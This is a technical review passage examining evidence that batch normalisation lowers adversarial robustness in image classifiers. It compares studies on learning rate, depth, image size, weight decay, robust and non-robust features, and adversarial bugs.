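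The other possible source of error is the scale of the logits, which can make the cross-entropy gradient vanish. The logit-difference loss avoids this, and for most pairs the two losses agree within a point or so. Two L2 results on CIFAR-10 are exceptions. When the logit-difference loss replaces cross-entropy, the accuracy of ResNet50 without BN falls from 29.2% to 17.1%, which shrinks the gap between the networks with and without BN from 20 points to 8. The accuracy of VGG16 with BN falls from 28.6% to 24.0%, which widens the gap from 5 points to 10. The ResNet50 drop looks like masking, but the same network shows no such drop under the L-infinity attack (49.3% and 49.2%), so the cause may be something else.

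Galloway and colleagues checked whether their attack had enough steps. On SVHN, doubling the step size lowered both networks' accuracy by 4 to 5 points and left the gap between them at 17 points. On CIFAR-10, doubling the number of steps against a VGG16 lowered its accuracy by only 0.4 points more. However, that network had BN, and the objection concerns networks without it.

Masking therefore probably does not explain why the gap exists. It is still a reason to distrust the exact size of the gap in any one pair of networks, because changing only the loss can shift it by 5 to 12 points.

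### Later tests

Testing with AutoAttack would settle most of this, but neither main study used it. The 2019 study predates it, and Benz and colleagues relied on PGD. *EasyRobust* (2025), a software toolkit for robust image classifiers, offers AutoAttack as its only measure of adversarial robustness, but no work from 2025 or 2026 appears to have used AutoAttack to repeat the standard-training comparison.

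Most recent studies address related questions rather than directly comparing networks with and without BN under attack. Soleymani and colleagues compared matched networks with and without BN, but only under random noise. *Admissibility of Stein Shrinkage for Batch Normalization* compares ways of estimating the batch statistics, so all its networks have BN. In *BatchNorm Layers have an Outsized Effect on Adversarial Robustness*, Zeise and Vlaar (2025) study how to train BN layers during adversarial training.

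*Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* (2024) repeats experiments on image classifiers with BN added and connects their vulnerability to the *margin*, the distance between a training example and the decision boundary. Ordinary training tends to push the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. Training with BN tends towards equal margins for all examples, which gives less protection against attack.

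*Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) comes closest to a recent replication. It examines networks whose layers limit how much they amplify their input. Removing the BN layers made these networks more robust, in line with the older results, but it also noticeably lowered their test accuracy and made them harder to optimise. The networks with and without BN therefore also differed in how well they had trained.

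## Whether the layer or the faster training causes the loss

At inference, BN is a fixed affine map that can be merged into the weights of the layer before it. A VGG trained with BN therefore computes the same function as an unnormalised VGG with different weights, so any harm must come from the weights that training finds. BN affects those weights in several ways, because it speeds up training, permits larger steps and deeper networks, and usually raises clean accuracy. If one of these advantages causes the vulnerability, other methods that ease training should cause similar vulnerability, and BN should be harmless where it brings no such advantage.

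### Learning rate and training time

The loss of robustness doesn't require the larger weight updates that BN tolerates, although these might lead to more fragile solutions. When Galloway and colleagues trained VGG8 on CIFAR-10 with and without BN at the same fixed learning rate of 0.01, accuracy under PGD was 17 points lower with BN (35.7% against 52.9%). They then started the BN network at 0.1, trained both networks for up to 350 epochs (passes through the training data) instead of 150, and cut both rates tenfold at epochs 150 and 250. Accuracy under PGD rose to 40.6% with BN and 55.6% without it, which narrowed the gap to 15 points. This run changed the rate and the schedule together, so it can't isolate the effect of the higher rate.

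Benz and colleagues also trained both networks in each pair with the same settings. They trained VGGs on CIFAR-10 and SVHN for 300 epochs with an initial learning rate of 0.01, and ResNet50s on CIFAR-10 for 350 epochs with an initial rate of 0.1. In separate runs, they varied the initial rate and tracked *local linearity*, which measures how similar the pixel gradient stays after a little noise is added. A high rate such as 0.5 raised local linearity early in training and lowered it by the end. This effect was minor compared with that of adding a normalisation layer, as were the effects of weight decay, depth, width and the choice of optimiser.

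Equal learning rates may not produce equal steps, though. The gradient for weights that feed a BN layer shrinks as those weights grow, so a rate of 0.01 produces a different relative change in the two networks, and the difference changes during training.

Training time is a more plausible cause. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) tracked BN networks during training on CIFAR-10 images enlarged to 256 by 256 pixels. When the networks were trained with little or no protection against attack, the loss on test images began to rise after about 50 epochs, although the error rate was still falling. Vulnerability rose with the loss, and stopping training early acted as a defence. Since BN speeds up training, a BN network might simply reach this stage sooner than an unnormalised one.

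The MNIST experiments of Galloway and colleagues suggest that extra training does not make an unnormalised network as fragile as one with BN, as it should if faster training caused the loss. They trained fully connected networks for 10 epochs with BN and 40 without, because the unnormalised ones took longer to converge. After 40 epochs, many unnormalised networks had both good clean accuracy and good robustness. BN networks rarely had both, whether they trained for 10 epochs or 40. Benz and colleagues likewise found that a ResNet18 had lower local linearity with BN than without it throughout training, including the early epochs.

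### Depth and batch size

BN also makes deeper networks trainable, and depth may itself reduce robustness. Galloway and colleagues compared VGGs of several depths on CIFAR-10, using the longer schedule and the higher learning rate for BN. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Layers | Clean, no BN | Clean, BN | Under PGD, no BN | Under PGD, BN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 89.3 | 90.5 | 55.6 | 40.6 |
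| 11 | 90.4 | 91.2 | 53.7 | 43.8 |
| 13 | 91.7 | 93.0 | 40.3 | 28.5 |
| 16 | – | 92.8 | – | 28.9 |
| 19 | – | 92.7 | – | 30.0 |

BN lowers the score by 10 to 15 points at every depth where both versions trained, so depth can't explain the gap. Architecture still matters, since going from 11 to 13 layers lowers the unnormalised network's score by 13 points, about as much as adding BN does. The BN networks' scores hardly change from 13 to 19 layers.

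On SVHN, the first attempt to train unnormalised VGGs with more than 8 layers failed. The BN versions with 11 to 19 layers kept 19% to 24% accuracy under the L-infinity attack, which is better than the 8-layer network with BN (10%) but worse than the 8-layer network without it (27%).

The MNIST networks covered a grid of depths and batch sizes, with 384 units in each layer and a learning rate proportional to the batch size. In BN networks of up to about 25 layers, robustness fell as the batch size grew. The unnormalised networks followed the same learning-rate rule and had no such trend, so the rule alone doesn't explain the fall. The noisy batch statistics from small batches may protect the network a little, and larger batches would remove that noise but keep the normalisation. However, dependence on the batch is unlikely to be the main problem. Layer and group normalisation don't use the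 other images in the batch, and in Benz and colleagues' tests they also lowered the accuracy of VGG11 on CIFAR-10 under an L2 attack, from 51% to 42% and 39% respectively.

The grid is less informative about the effect of depth on robustness in unnormalised networks. Galloway and colleagues report in their main text that robustness increased with depth, but in the appendix they report little or no relationship.

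### Clean accuracy

Higher accuracy doesn't seem to explain why BN reduces robustness, even though more accurate classifiers are often less robust. The clearest evidence is an MNIST network in which Galloway and colleagues added BN to one hidden layer. Its accuracy under attack fell from 66.7% to 22.9%, while its clean accuracy barely changed (97.95% without BN and 97.88% with it). The network had two hidden layers, each with half as many units as the image has pixels. The attack took 100 steps within an L-infinity budget of 0.1, a tenth of the pixels' standard deviation. Random noise lowered accuracy to 93.0% without BN and 76.6% with it.

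Results with instance normalisation support the same conclusion. In Benz and colleagues' tests of VGG11 on CIFAR-10, it reduced robust accuracy under the L2 attack from 51.3% to 31.4%, even though it also reduced clean accuracy, from 90.1% to 88.4%.

The VGG results above are mixed across networks of different depths with similar clean accuracy. VGG8 with BN and VGG11 without it both have a clean accuracy of about 90.4%, and the BN network is 13 points less robust. But VGG11 with BN is 3.5 points more robust than VGG13 without it, at similar clean accuracies of 91.2% and 91.7%. Replacing a BN network with a deeper unnormalised VGG therefore doesn't improve robustness at about 91.5% clean accuracy. BN reduces robustness within a fixed architecture, but the choice of architecture can outweigh that loss.

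### Image size and weight decay

Galloway and colleagues also accuse BN of distorting an earlier result on image size. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues had argued that networks become more vulnerable as the number of pixel values, *d*, increases. Their argument starts with a single neuron connected to every pixel. Standard initialisation gives its weights a variance of 1/*d*, which keeps the output at roughly the same scale for any image size. A typical weight is then about $1/\sqrt{d}$. An L-infinity attacker moves each pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, so all the contributions add up:

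$$\epsilon\sum_{i=1}^{d}|w_i| \;\approx\; \epsilon\, d\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} \;=\; \epsilon\sqrt{d}.$$

For a square greyscale image, $\sqrt{d}$ is the width in pixels, so doubling the width doubles the change in the output. Random noise changes the output much less because its contributions mostly cancel. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved the same growth for fully connected and convolutional networks at initialisation. Their proof does not cover BN or residual connections.

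One test of whether the growth survives training used CIFAR-10 images enlarged from 32 pixels a side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels. After standard training, the gradients still grew in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$, and vulnerability grew with them. Adversarial training weakened this trend and, at high strength, removed it, but by then accuracy on clean images had begun to fall.

All these trained networks had BN after every convolution. Galloway and colleagues argue that BN was a *confounder*, a second influence whose effect Simon-Gabriel and colleagues had not separated from that of image size. Galloway's group repeated the test on enlarged MNIST images, starting with a single linear layer and no BN.

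In this simple model, accuracy under a one-step attack followed the same trend, falling from 53.9% at the original width of 28 pixels to about 18% at 56 and 5% at 84. With *weight decay*, a penalty on large weights, accuracy under attack stayed between 52% and 54% at every width up to 112, and clean accuracy fell by little more than one point.

Their explanation is based on the scale of the loss. A linear classifier's score is the length of its weight vector multiplied by the image's distance from the decision boundary. If the vector is long, correctly classified images have almost no loss even when they lie close to the boundary, so training does little to move the boundary away from them. Weight decay keeps the vector short, so every image's distance affects training.

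Copying pixels probably contributes too. Copies of a pixel always have the same value, so their weights receive the same gradient. If two copies start with different random weights, weight decay shrinks the difference at every step, but training without weight decay never removes it. The difference doesn't affect the classifier's output on clean images, but an attacker can exploit it by changing each copy separately. Copying can't be the only cause, though, because Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found much the same dependence on image size when they scaled down real 256-pixel photographs.

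Galloway and colleagues then returned to the network with two hidden layers, using the same strength of weight decay as for the linear model. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Width | BN | Clean | Under attack | Clean, weight decay | Under attack, weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | no | 97.95 | 66.7 | – | – |
| 28 | yes | 97.88 | 22.9 | – | – |
| 56 | no | 98.19 | 53.2 | 97.62 | 87.9 |
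| 56 | yes | 98.22 | 8.6 | 96.23 | 66.2 |
| 84 | no | 98.27 | 47.6 | 96.99 | 87.9 |
| 84 | yes | 98.28 | 6.1 | 93.30 | 65.1 |

These numbers don't really support the claim that BN caused the growth. Without BN or weight decay, accuracy under attack still falls from 66.7% to 47.6% as the images get larger. The loss under attack rises 1.7-fold at width 56 and 2.2-fold at width 84, compared with 1.8-fold and 2.3-fold in the BN network. At every width, BN multiplies that loss by a little over three. BN and image size therefore appear to reduce robustness almost independently.

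Weight decay stops the growth in both networks. Between widths 56 and 84, accuracy under attack stays at 87.9% without BN and falls only from 66.2% to 65.1% with it. BN still lowers accuracy under attack by about 22 points. At width 84, weight decay also lowers clean accuracy by 5 points with BN, compared with 1.3 points without it, although BN weakens the effect of weight decay on the layer that BN normalises.

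The two papers disagree less than their claims suggest. Galloway and colleagues conclude that vulnerability has no inherent relationship with input dimension, but Simon-Gabriel and colleagues had already found that strong enough regularisation removes the relationship. The linear model needed stronger weight decay for larger images, with penalties of 0.01, 0.0225 and 0.05 at widths 56, 84 and 112. At least on MNIST, larger images therefore seem to increase vulnerability in a way that a suitable penalty can correct.

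Later work has not linked the size effect to BN either. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) finds that robustness generally falls as images get larger, but under most attacks it also worsens when they are very small. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026), Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues scaled high-resolution images down to between 64 and 400 pixels a side and trained four types of network at each size. Attacks became easier as resolution rose. One of the four used a vision transformer, which normally has layer normalisation instead of BN. On photographs of vegetable seeds, the mean squared change needed to fool it on 90% of images was ten times smaller at 400 pixels than at 64, whereas the $\sqrt{d}$ rule would predict a 39-fold drop. This network first resizes every image to 224 by 224, which complicates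 the comparison. The researchers leave open whether the data and geometry or the architecture cause the trend.

### Fixup and shortcut connections

If easier training causes fragility, other aids to training should cause it too. Fixup is a useful test because it makes residual networks trainable by adjusting their initial weights. Galloway and colleagues found that a WideResNet with BN was 5 points less accurate than one with Fixup under the L-infinity attack, but only about 1 point less accurate under the L2 attack. Both networks had fitted the training data by the end of training, so neither had an obvious advantage in training.

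However, the Fixup network keeps one BN layer, and a single BN layer was enough to cause the large drop on MNIST. The comparison may therefore understate the effect of removing BN completely.

Benz and colleagues compared Fixup with BN on a smaller residual network. Clean accuracy was almost the same, but local linearity was lower with BN. They also tested *shortcuts*, the connections that carry a residual block's input past its layers and make deep networks easier to train. Removing the shortcuts from a 20-layer ResNet had almost no effect on local linearity. In a 56-layer ResNet, removing them made a clear difference early in training, but little of that difference remained at the end. So Fixup and shortcuts both ease training, but neither produced the loss of local linearity that BN does.

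Local linearity is only a proxy for robustness, and these results come from training curves for a few small networks. The proxy can be misleading, as it was for weight decay, which greatly raised robust accuracy on MNIST but barely affected local linearity in Benz and colleagues' tests, though those tests used different data and probably weaker penalties. Shortcuts may also reduce robustness in ways that local linearity doesn't capture. Galloway and colleagues found their residual networks consistently less robust than their VGGs, with or without BN, and called for a separate test of shortcuts. Their WideResNets were also much deeper and wider than their VGG8s, so the cause is unclear.

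Benz and colleagues also argue against the view that BN works by smoothing the loss. Instance, layer and group normalisation all reduce local linearity, but in their tests none made the gradient as predictable during training as BN did. They tentatively suggest that reduced covariate shift is the more likely common factor. The argument is weak, because BN could help training by smoothing the loss and harm robustness for some other reason.

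### Whether vulnerability is the price of speed

Leaving BN out of standard training slows training and lowers clean accuracy. The unnormalised MNIST networks took four times as many epochs, and some with 55 or 60 layers failed at large batch sizes until the researchers lowered the learning rate. Across the two studies, VGGs on CIFAR-10 lost 0.8 to 2.4 points of clean accuracy without BN. ResNets on ImageNet lost more in Benz and colleagues' tests, falling from 70.5% to 66.5% for ResNet18 and from 76.5% to 71.6% for ResNet50. Fixup can limit the drop in accuracy, as the WideResNet with Fixup was only 1.3 points less accurate than the one with BN.

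BN can reduce robustness even where it makes training harder. Galloway and colleagues trained small networks to tell apart points on two circles, of radius 1 and 1.3. The unnormalised network learned the task at learning rates up to 0.1, while the BN network failed at 0.01. At a rate of 0.001, both classified every training point correctly. With random noise added to new points, the BN network got 94.8% right and the unnormalised one 96.1%. The difference is small and the task is artificial, but faster training can't explain the BN network's lower accuracy.

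These tests make it unlikely that faster training alone causes the loss of robustness. BN lowers robustness at equal learning rates, at almost equal clean accuracy, and in networks that trained for fewer epochs than comparable networks without BN. Fixup and shortcuts make training easier without the same loss of local linearity. Faster training may still explain part of the gap in some networks, since long training can itself reduce robustness.

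None of these designs separates BN's effect on optimisation from the normalisation itself. Galloway and colleagues and Benz and colleagues matched training recipes or compared finished networks, without stopping each pair at the same training loss. Removing BN also removes the batch noise and the affine parameters, and Fixup adds scalar multipliers. There are no comparisons at greater depths where the unnormalised network won't train.

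It may not be possible to separate the layer's effect completely from that of faster training. Benz and colleagues trained a ResNet18 on images in which a small perturbation could reverse every useful pattern. The network began to learn after about 25 epochs with BN, but never did better than guessing without it. In that experiment, BN let the network learn these fragile patterns by helping with optimisation.

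## The view that batch normalisation favours non-robust features

The finding that a ResNet18 learned fragile patterns only with BN is part of a wider argument by Benz and colleagues about what networks learn from images. Under standard training, a classifier will use any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not a person could see it. BN helps it use more of these patterns, which raises clean accuracy. Benz and colleagues claim that a tiny perturbation can reverse most of the extra patterns. If so, these patterns also lower robust accuracy. On this view, the fragile patterns are already in the data and BN only makes them easier to learn, so the loss of robustness doesn't require a flaw in BN itself.

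### Useful, robust and non-robust features

The argument borrows its terms from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. Take a problem with two classes, *y* = +1 and *y* = −1. A *feature* is any function *f* that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. A feature is *useful* if it agrees with the label on average:

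$$\mathbb{E}\left[y\,f(x)\right] \ge \rho \quad\text{for some } \rho>0 .$$

It is *robustly useful* if it still agrees after an attacker has picked the worst perturbation from the allowed set $\Delta$:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta} y\,f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma \quad\text{for some } \gamma>0 .$$

A *non-robust feature* passes the first test and fails the second, because the attacker can make it point to the wrong class on average.

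For example, suppose each image has a large patch and a faint texture, and the classes are equally common. The patch measures 10*y* levels in 90% of images and −10*y* in the rest. The texture measures *y* levels in 95% of images and −*y* in the rest. After scaling, the patch has a usefulness of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and the texture 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. If an attacker moves each measurement by 2 levels, the scaled patch shifts by 0.2 and the scaled texture by 2, which reduces their usefulness to 0.6 and −1.1. A classifier that uses only the patch gets 90% of images right with or without the attack, while one that uses only the texture gets 95% right on clean images and none right under attack.

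Standard training rewards only usefulness, so it does not favour the patch. To show that real images contain such textures, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets in which only fragile patterns matched the labels. They perturbed each CIFAR-10 image slightly until a standard classifier assigned it to some other class *t*, then labelled it *t*, so the labels look wrong to a person. When they chose *t* at random, a network trained on these images still classified 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly, against 95.3% after normal training. When they used a fixed rule to choose *t* from the original class, the visible content was consistently paired with the wrong label, and the network still reached 43.7%. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated both experiments in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and got 62.0% and 33.4%.

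Ilyas and colleagues also built the opposite kind of dataset, which should hold mainly the features that a robust network uses. For each training image, they took an unrelated image and altered it until it activated the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network as the training image did. Standard training on this *robust dataset* produced a network with substantial robustness.

None of these experiments compared networks with and without BN. Benz and colleagues added that comparison.

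### Instance, layer and group normalisation

If BN favours non-robust features because it normalises activations, other normalisation layers should also reduce robustness. Benz and colleagues tested this with the same L2 attack they used in their BN comparison. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent.

| Network | None | Batch | Instance | Layer | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, VGG11 | 63.9 | 51.2 | 45.8 | 56.8 | 56.4 |
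| SVHN, VGG16 | 62.2 | 52.9 | 47.4 | 59.6 | 59.5 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG11 | 51.3 | 39.3 | 31.4 | 42.4 | 39.4 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 34.0 | 28.6 | 13.4 | 28.9 | 26.7 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | 29.2 | 9.2 | 10.8 | 7.2 | 6.4 |
| ImageNet, ResNet18 | 30.4 | 16.8 | 14.3 | 19.7 | 19.8 |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 28.0 | 19.5 | 13.7 | 17.4 | 20.3 |

Every normalised network is less robust than its unnormalised counterpart. The ResNet50 gaps on CIFAR-10 probably overstate the difference, since the unnormalised network lost 12 points of accuracy when the attack used a different loss. Instance normalisation is the least robust in six of the seven rows. Benz and colleagues suspect that it discards an image's style, such as its colour, which is probably a robust feature because altering it requires large pixel changes.

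The table adds to the evidence that dependence on the batch is not the main problem. It is weaker evidence that normalisation favours non-robust features, because any harmful effect shared by the four normalisation layers would produce the same pattern. It also fits poorly with the idea that normalisation simply adds fragile features to the robust ones, because in six of the 28 comparisons (four with instance and two with layer normalisation) the normalised network was also less accurate on clean images. In those cases normalisation must have weakened or displaced useful features.

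### Corruptions and extracted features

In the corruption tests, unnormalised networks did better with noise, and normalised ones did better with fog and contrast changes. Adversarial training has the opposite effect to normalisation, improving accuracy on noisy images and reducing it on foggy or low-contrast ones. Because an adversarially trained network should rely mainly on robust features, Benz and colleagues infer that noise mostly damages non-robust features, while fog and contrast changes mostly damage robust ones. Noise would then harm normalised networks more because they rely more on non-robust features.

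This inference is loose. Instance normalisation was especially robust to contrast changes, which Benz and colleagues take as a sign that it depends least on robust features. But lowering an image's contrast shrinks the spread of its activations, and instance normalisation divides by that spread, so it largely undoes the change whatever features the network uses. BN's running statistics also complicate the comparison. In an earlier version of the study, *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*, Benz, Zhang and Kweon (2020) noted that BN did worse than the other three layers on every corruption. They attributed this to the mismatch between clean and corrupted images, which recomputing the statistics on corrupted images can reduce.

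The supplement describes another test, using features extracted from five VGG16 networks. Benz and colleagues altered an image from one class until one network's last hidden layer responded as it did to an image from another class, then tested the altered image on the other four networks. Features from the unnormalised network transferred best, with an average score of 74%. The averages were 56% for both layer and group normalisation, 52% for BN and 37% for instance normalisation. Features from adversarially trained networks transferred better overall, so Benz and colleagues take good transfer as a sign of robust features.

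### Local Input Gradient Similarity

Robust accuracy is a poor measure of how fragile a network's features are, because it also depends on how much the network has learned. A network that classifies 40% of clean images correctly can't do much better than 40% under attack, however robust its features. Benz and colleagues wanted to measure the balance between robust and non-robust features separately from their total usefulness. They pictured usefulness as the number of features and robustness as the ratio of robust to non-robust ones.

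Their measure is *Local Input Gradient Similarity* (LIGS), the "local linearity" of their training-curve comparisons. It compares the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels at an image *x* and at a copy with a little noise $\nu$ added:

$$\text{LIGS} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\nabla_x L(x,y)\cdot\nabla_x L(x+\nu,y)}{\|\nabla_x L(x,y)\|\;\|\nabla_x L(x+\nu,y)\|}\right].$$

This is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. With two pixels, gradients of (3, 4) and (4, 3) give 24/25 = 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) are at right angles and give 0. The noise normally has a standard deviation of 0.01 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, or about 2.6 levels on a scale of 0 to 255. LIGS doesn't depend on whether the network's answer is right, so Benz and colleagues treat it as independent of accuracy.

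LIGS fell during standard training, and all four normalisation layers lowered it, on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Replacing the Gaussian noise with uniform noise or with FGSM or PGD perturbations did not change the ranking of networks with and without BN. Training networks to keep LIGS high improved robust accuracy by a large margin and changed clean accuracy little. So LIGS does seem to have some connection with robustness.

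However, LIGS measures how sharply the loss surface bends near an image, not whether the network's features are robust. Suppose the classifier that uses only the faint texture is linear. Its loss gradient points along the texture at every image, so its LIGS is exactly 1, yet its robust accuracy is zero. A linear classifier that uses only the patch also has a LIGS of 1, although the patch is a robust feature and the texture is not. In deep networks, sharp bending may well accompany fragile features, but Benz and colleagues define the robustness of a network's features as local linearity, so they assume this link rather than test it.

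### Training on separated features

The dataset experiments are more direct. Benz and colleagues used Ilyas and colleagues' methods to extract datasets from a ResNet50, then trained ResNet18s on them for 150 epochs, with and without BN.

On the robust dataset, LIGS stayed above 0.9. In the dataset with random target labels, only non-robust features were useful, and the ResNet18 could learn it only with BN. On this dataset, LIGS rose during the roughly 25 epochs before learning began, then fell sharply. Benz and colleagues saw this delay with several random seeds and suggest that the network first learns features that are robust but hardly useful.

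They then made the two kinds of feature conflict by adding small perturbations to images from the robust dataset. Each perturbation pointed to a different class, which became the image's label. An image might, for example, have the robust features of a dog, the non-robust features of a deer and the label "deer". An ordinary photograph of a dog has both kinds of dog feature. A network that has learned to associate robust dog features with the label "deer" will classify the photograph as a deer, while one that relies on non-robust features will classify it as a dog. The network's predictions on ordinary test images therefore show which kind of feature it has learned.

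With BN, the share of answers that followed the robust features rose to about 80% in the first few epochs and then fell sharply, while the share that followed the non-robust features rose slowly and eventually overtook it. Without BN, the network followed only the robust features throughout.

This is the best evidence for the claim. Here the unnormalised network clearly learned, so a general failure to train can't explain the difference. Robust or non-robust features alone were enough to predict the training labels, but only the BN network relied mainly on the non-robust ones.

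### Difficulty or preference

The failure on the random-target dataset is easier to explain away, because the network without BN may have been unable to learn these patterns under the chosen settings. That would not show that it prefers other patterns when both are available. Even the BN network needed 25 epochs to start learning. The learning rate was 0.01 and was cut tenfold at epochs 50 and 100, so if the unnormalised network needed just over twice as long, the first cut came before it could start. On MNIST, the unnormalised networks of Galloway and colleagues took four times as many epochs as the BN ones. A Fixup network, or a longer run at the full learning rate, would have been a useful control.

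The perturbations may also have suited the BN network better. Benz and colleagues computed them on a ResNet50, an architecture that normally includes BN, so the dataset probably contains the fragile patterns that a BN network uses. An unnormalised network might rely on different ones. Ilyas and colleagues found that the source network's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that learned best from such a dataset. In Galloway and colleagues' transfer tests, attacks from a BN source fooled BN targets more often than unnormalised targets. Together, these results suggest that an unnormalised network should learn less from a BN network's perturbations, even if it has no general difficulty with non-robust features. The same objection applies to the experiment with conflicting labels. Repeating both experiments with perturbations from an unnormalised source would test it.

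Training speed could also affect the results of the conflict experiment. If all networks learn robust features first and fragile ones later, a slower network may not have reached the later stage. The MNIST results count against this explanation, since longer training didn't make the unnormalised networks as fragile as the BN ones. But the MNIST networks were small and fully connected, and their task was much easier.

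Benz and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They say that BN shifts networks towards non-robust features by improving optimisation, and that explaining the shift and explaining the optimisation are essentially the same problem, so their account doesn't require BN to have a built-in preference for these features. But they found in their own tests of Fixup and shortcuts that easier training doesn't necessarily lower LIGS, so something specific to normalisation still needs explaining.

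### Low-variance features

One possible explanation is that normalisation changes the relative size of the weights needed to use different features. In *Counterbalancing Teacher*, Asgari Taghanaki, Gholami and colleagues (2022) argue that BN makes networks rely on *low-variance features*, which predict the label well in the training data but vary little. Their theory concerns linear regression in which many sets of weights fit the data exactly. Gradient descent finds the set with the smallest total squared weight, and normalising the inputs changes which set that is.

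A dataset with two training points shows how normalisation can shift weight towards a low-variance feature. The points are (2, 1) with target 1 and (−2, −1) with target −1, so the features have standard deviations of 2 and 1. Any weights with $2\theta_1+\theta_2=1$ fit both points, and the smallest such weights are (0.4, 0.2). After normalisation, the points become (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the smallest weights are (0.5, 0.5). Dividing these by the standard deviations gives (0.25, 0.5) in the original units. Normalisation has raised the weight on the low-variance feature from 0.2 to 0.5 and lowered the other from 0.4 to 0.25.

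Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues don't discuss attacks in this model, but the effect can be calculated. An L2 attacker must move a training point by $1/\|\theta\|$ to bring the output to zero, which is 2.24 without normalisation and 1.79 with it. The unnormalised solution has the smallest possible weights, so in this model normalising can only shorten the distance. The model therefore gives a reason for BN to reduce robustness even when both versions fit the data perfectly and train without difficulty.

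The difference between the two solutions shrinks as the training data grow and disappears once there are more examples than weights. The model also normalises the inputs once, while BN normalises the activations at many layers as the weights change. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues only conjecture that the same thing happens in each layer of a deep network.

They tested this by training networks to tell handwritten 2s from 3s after adding a red and a blue square to every 3. When they removed both squares at test time, the BN network failed badly, while the unnormalised one stayed accurate. Image maps showed that the BN network had relied mainly on the squares. But the squares are solid blocks of colour, which an attacker could not remove with a small perturbation, so they are low-variance features that are robust in Ilyas and colleagues' sense. The experiment supports the claim that BN encourages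 reliance on a few consistent cues, but it does not show whether those cues are usually fragile.

Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues found that networks without normalisation did better on CIFAR-10-C than those with batch, layer or instance normalisation. They then trained a network with batch normalisation to imitate the internal representations of a frozen copy without it, which reduced the error on corrupted images by about 4% for a WideResNet and 3% for a ResNeXt.

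Their results for three-dimensional shapes are less clear. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of a PointNet (a classifier for sets of points in space) with and without BN.

| Test set | With BN | Without BN |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 89.1 | 88.0 |
| Noise | 74.7 | 78.7 |
| Sparse points | 60.5 | 72.6 |
| Missing part | 81.5 | 76.8 |
| Occlusion | 39.5 | 35.1 |

Removing BN helped with noise and sparse points but hurt when part of the shape was missing or hidden. The second result counts against the idea that BN makes the network depend on a few dominant cues, because such a network should do worst when parts are missing. None of these tests used adversarial attacks, so the link with adversarial robustness rests on the linear model.

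### Attacks that use no feature

Ilyas and colleagues never claimed that all adversarial examples exploit non-robust features, and Crawford and colleagues have since tried to measure how many do. They trained four extra copies of a network from different random starting weights and checked whether a successful attack on the original also changed the copies' average prediction. If it did, the attack had probably altered a pattern in the data that all the networks use. If the prediction barely changed, they called the attack an *adversarial bug*, meaning that it exploits a flaw specific to one network's weights.

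Their score is close to 0 for a bug and about 1 when the change, as measured on the copies, is as large as the difference between two real images of the two classes. For a ResNet50 after standard training on CIFAR-10, 51.4% of successful attacks at a budget of 1 level scored below 0.05. The share fell to 32.3% at 3 levels, 10.4% at 5 and 0.1% at 8.

Benz and colleagues used an L-infinity budget of 1 level, at which bugs are common. Their L2 budget was 0.25, while Crawford and colleagues found that changing the features of their standard CIFAR-10 network took an average L2 perturbation of 0.38. Some of the gap between networks with and without BN could therefore come from bugs.

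LIGS may also partly measure bugs. Crawford and colleagues found that bugs lie in sharp dips in the loss, while the loss curves about as much around attacks that change features as it does around natural images. They also tested *sharpness-aware minimisation*, a training method that looks for weights in flat regions of the loss. At one perturbation level, it raised robust accuracy from 66.5% to 79.1% and cut the share of attacks scoring below 0.05 from 51.4% to 9.2%. But the L2 perturbation needed to change the features stayed at 0.38, compared with 1.61 for an adversarially trained network. So a network can become more robust to small attacks while its features stay equally fragile. Conversely, BN might create more blind spots without making the features more fragile.

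The transfer results suggest the same conclusion. Ilyas and colleagues argue that attacks transfer because different networks share non-robust features, so attacks made on a network that relied more on those features should transfer well. Attacks made on BN networks transfer poorly. Benz and colleagues can reply that robust features transfer even better, but by the standard of Crawford and colleagues, poor transfer suggests bugs. This is only a hint, because Crawford and colleagues compared copies of one architecture, while Benz and colleagues attacked different architectures.

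However, bugs can't explain the conflict experiment. When Crawford and colleagues trained networks on perturbations designed not to transfer, accuracy on ordinary images was close to chance (11.3% with random targets and 7.8% with fixed ones). In the conflict experiment, the BN network of Benz and colleagues did learn to classify ordinary images from perturbations, so it must have learned real but fragile patterns in the data.

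Crawford and colleagues also cast doubt on how cleanly the datasets separate the two kinds of feature. Their network trained on a robust dataset kept 42.2% accuracy against attacks of 3 levels but only 2.0% at 8 levels, while an adversarially trained network kept 61.6% at 8 levels. Most of the successful attacks at 8 levels changed features, so non-robust features had reappeared. A network trained on a robust dataset can still use non-robust features, because the features also depend on how the network processes the images.

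*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) offers another general explanation of adversarial examples, attributing them to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. No work from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the dataset experiments of Benz and colleagues with and without BN. Applying the score of Crawford and colleagues to matched pairs of networks would show whether the additional attacks that succeed against BN networks are bugs or changes to features.

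## The view that batch normalisation amplifies small input changes

For a perturbation of one intensity level per pixel to reorder the logits, the network must amplify it. BN is an obvious candidate for the source of this amplification because it rescales every channel, sometimes by a factor far above 1. The amplification would matter whether the amplified pattern is a fragile feature of the data or a flaw specific to one network. The effect is easy to calculate for one layer, but much harder to show building up across a trained network.

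### The gain of one layer

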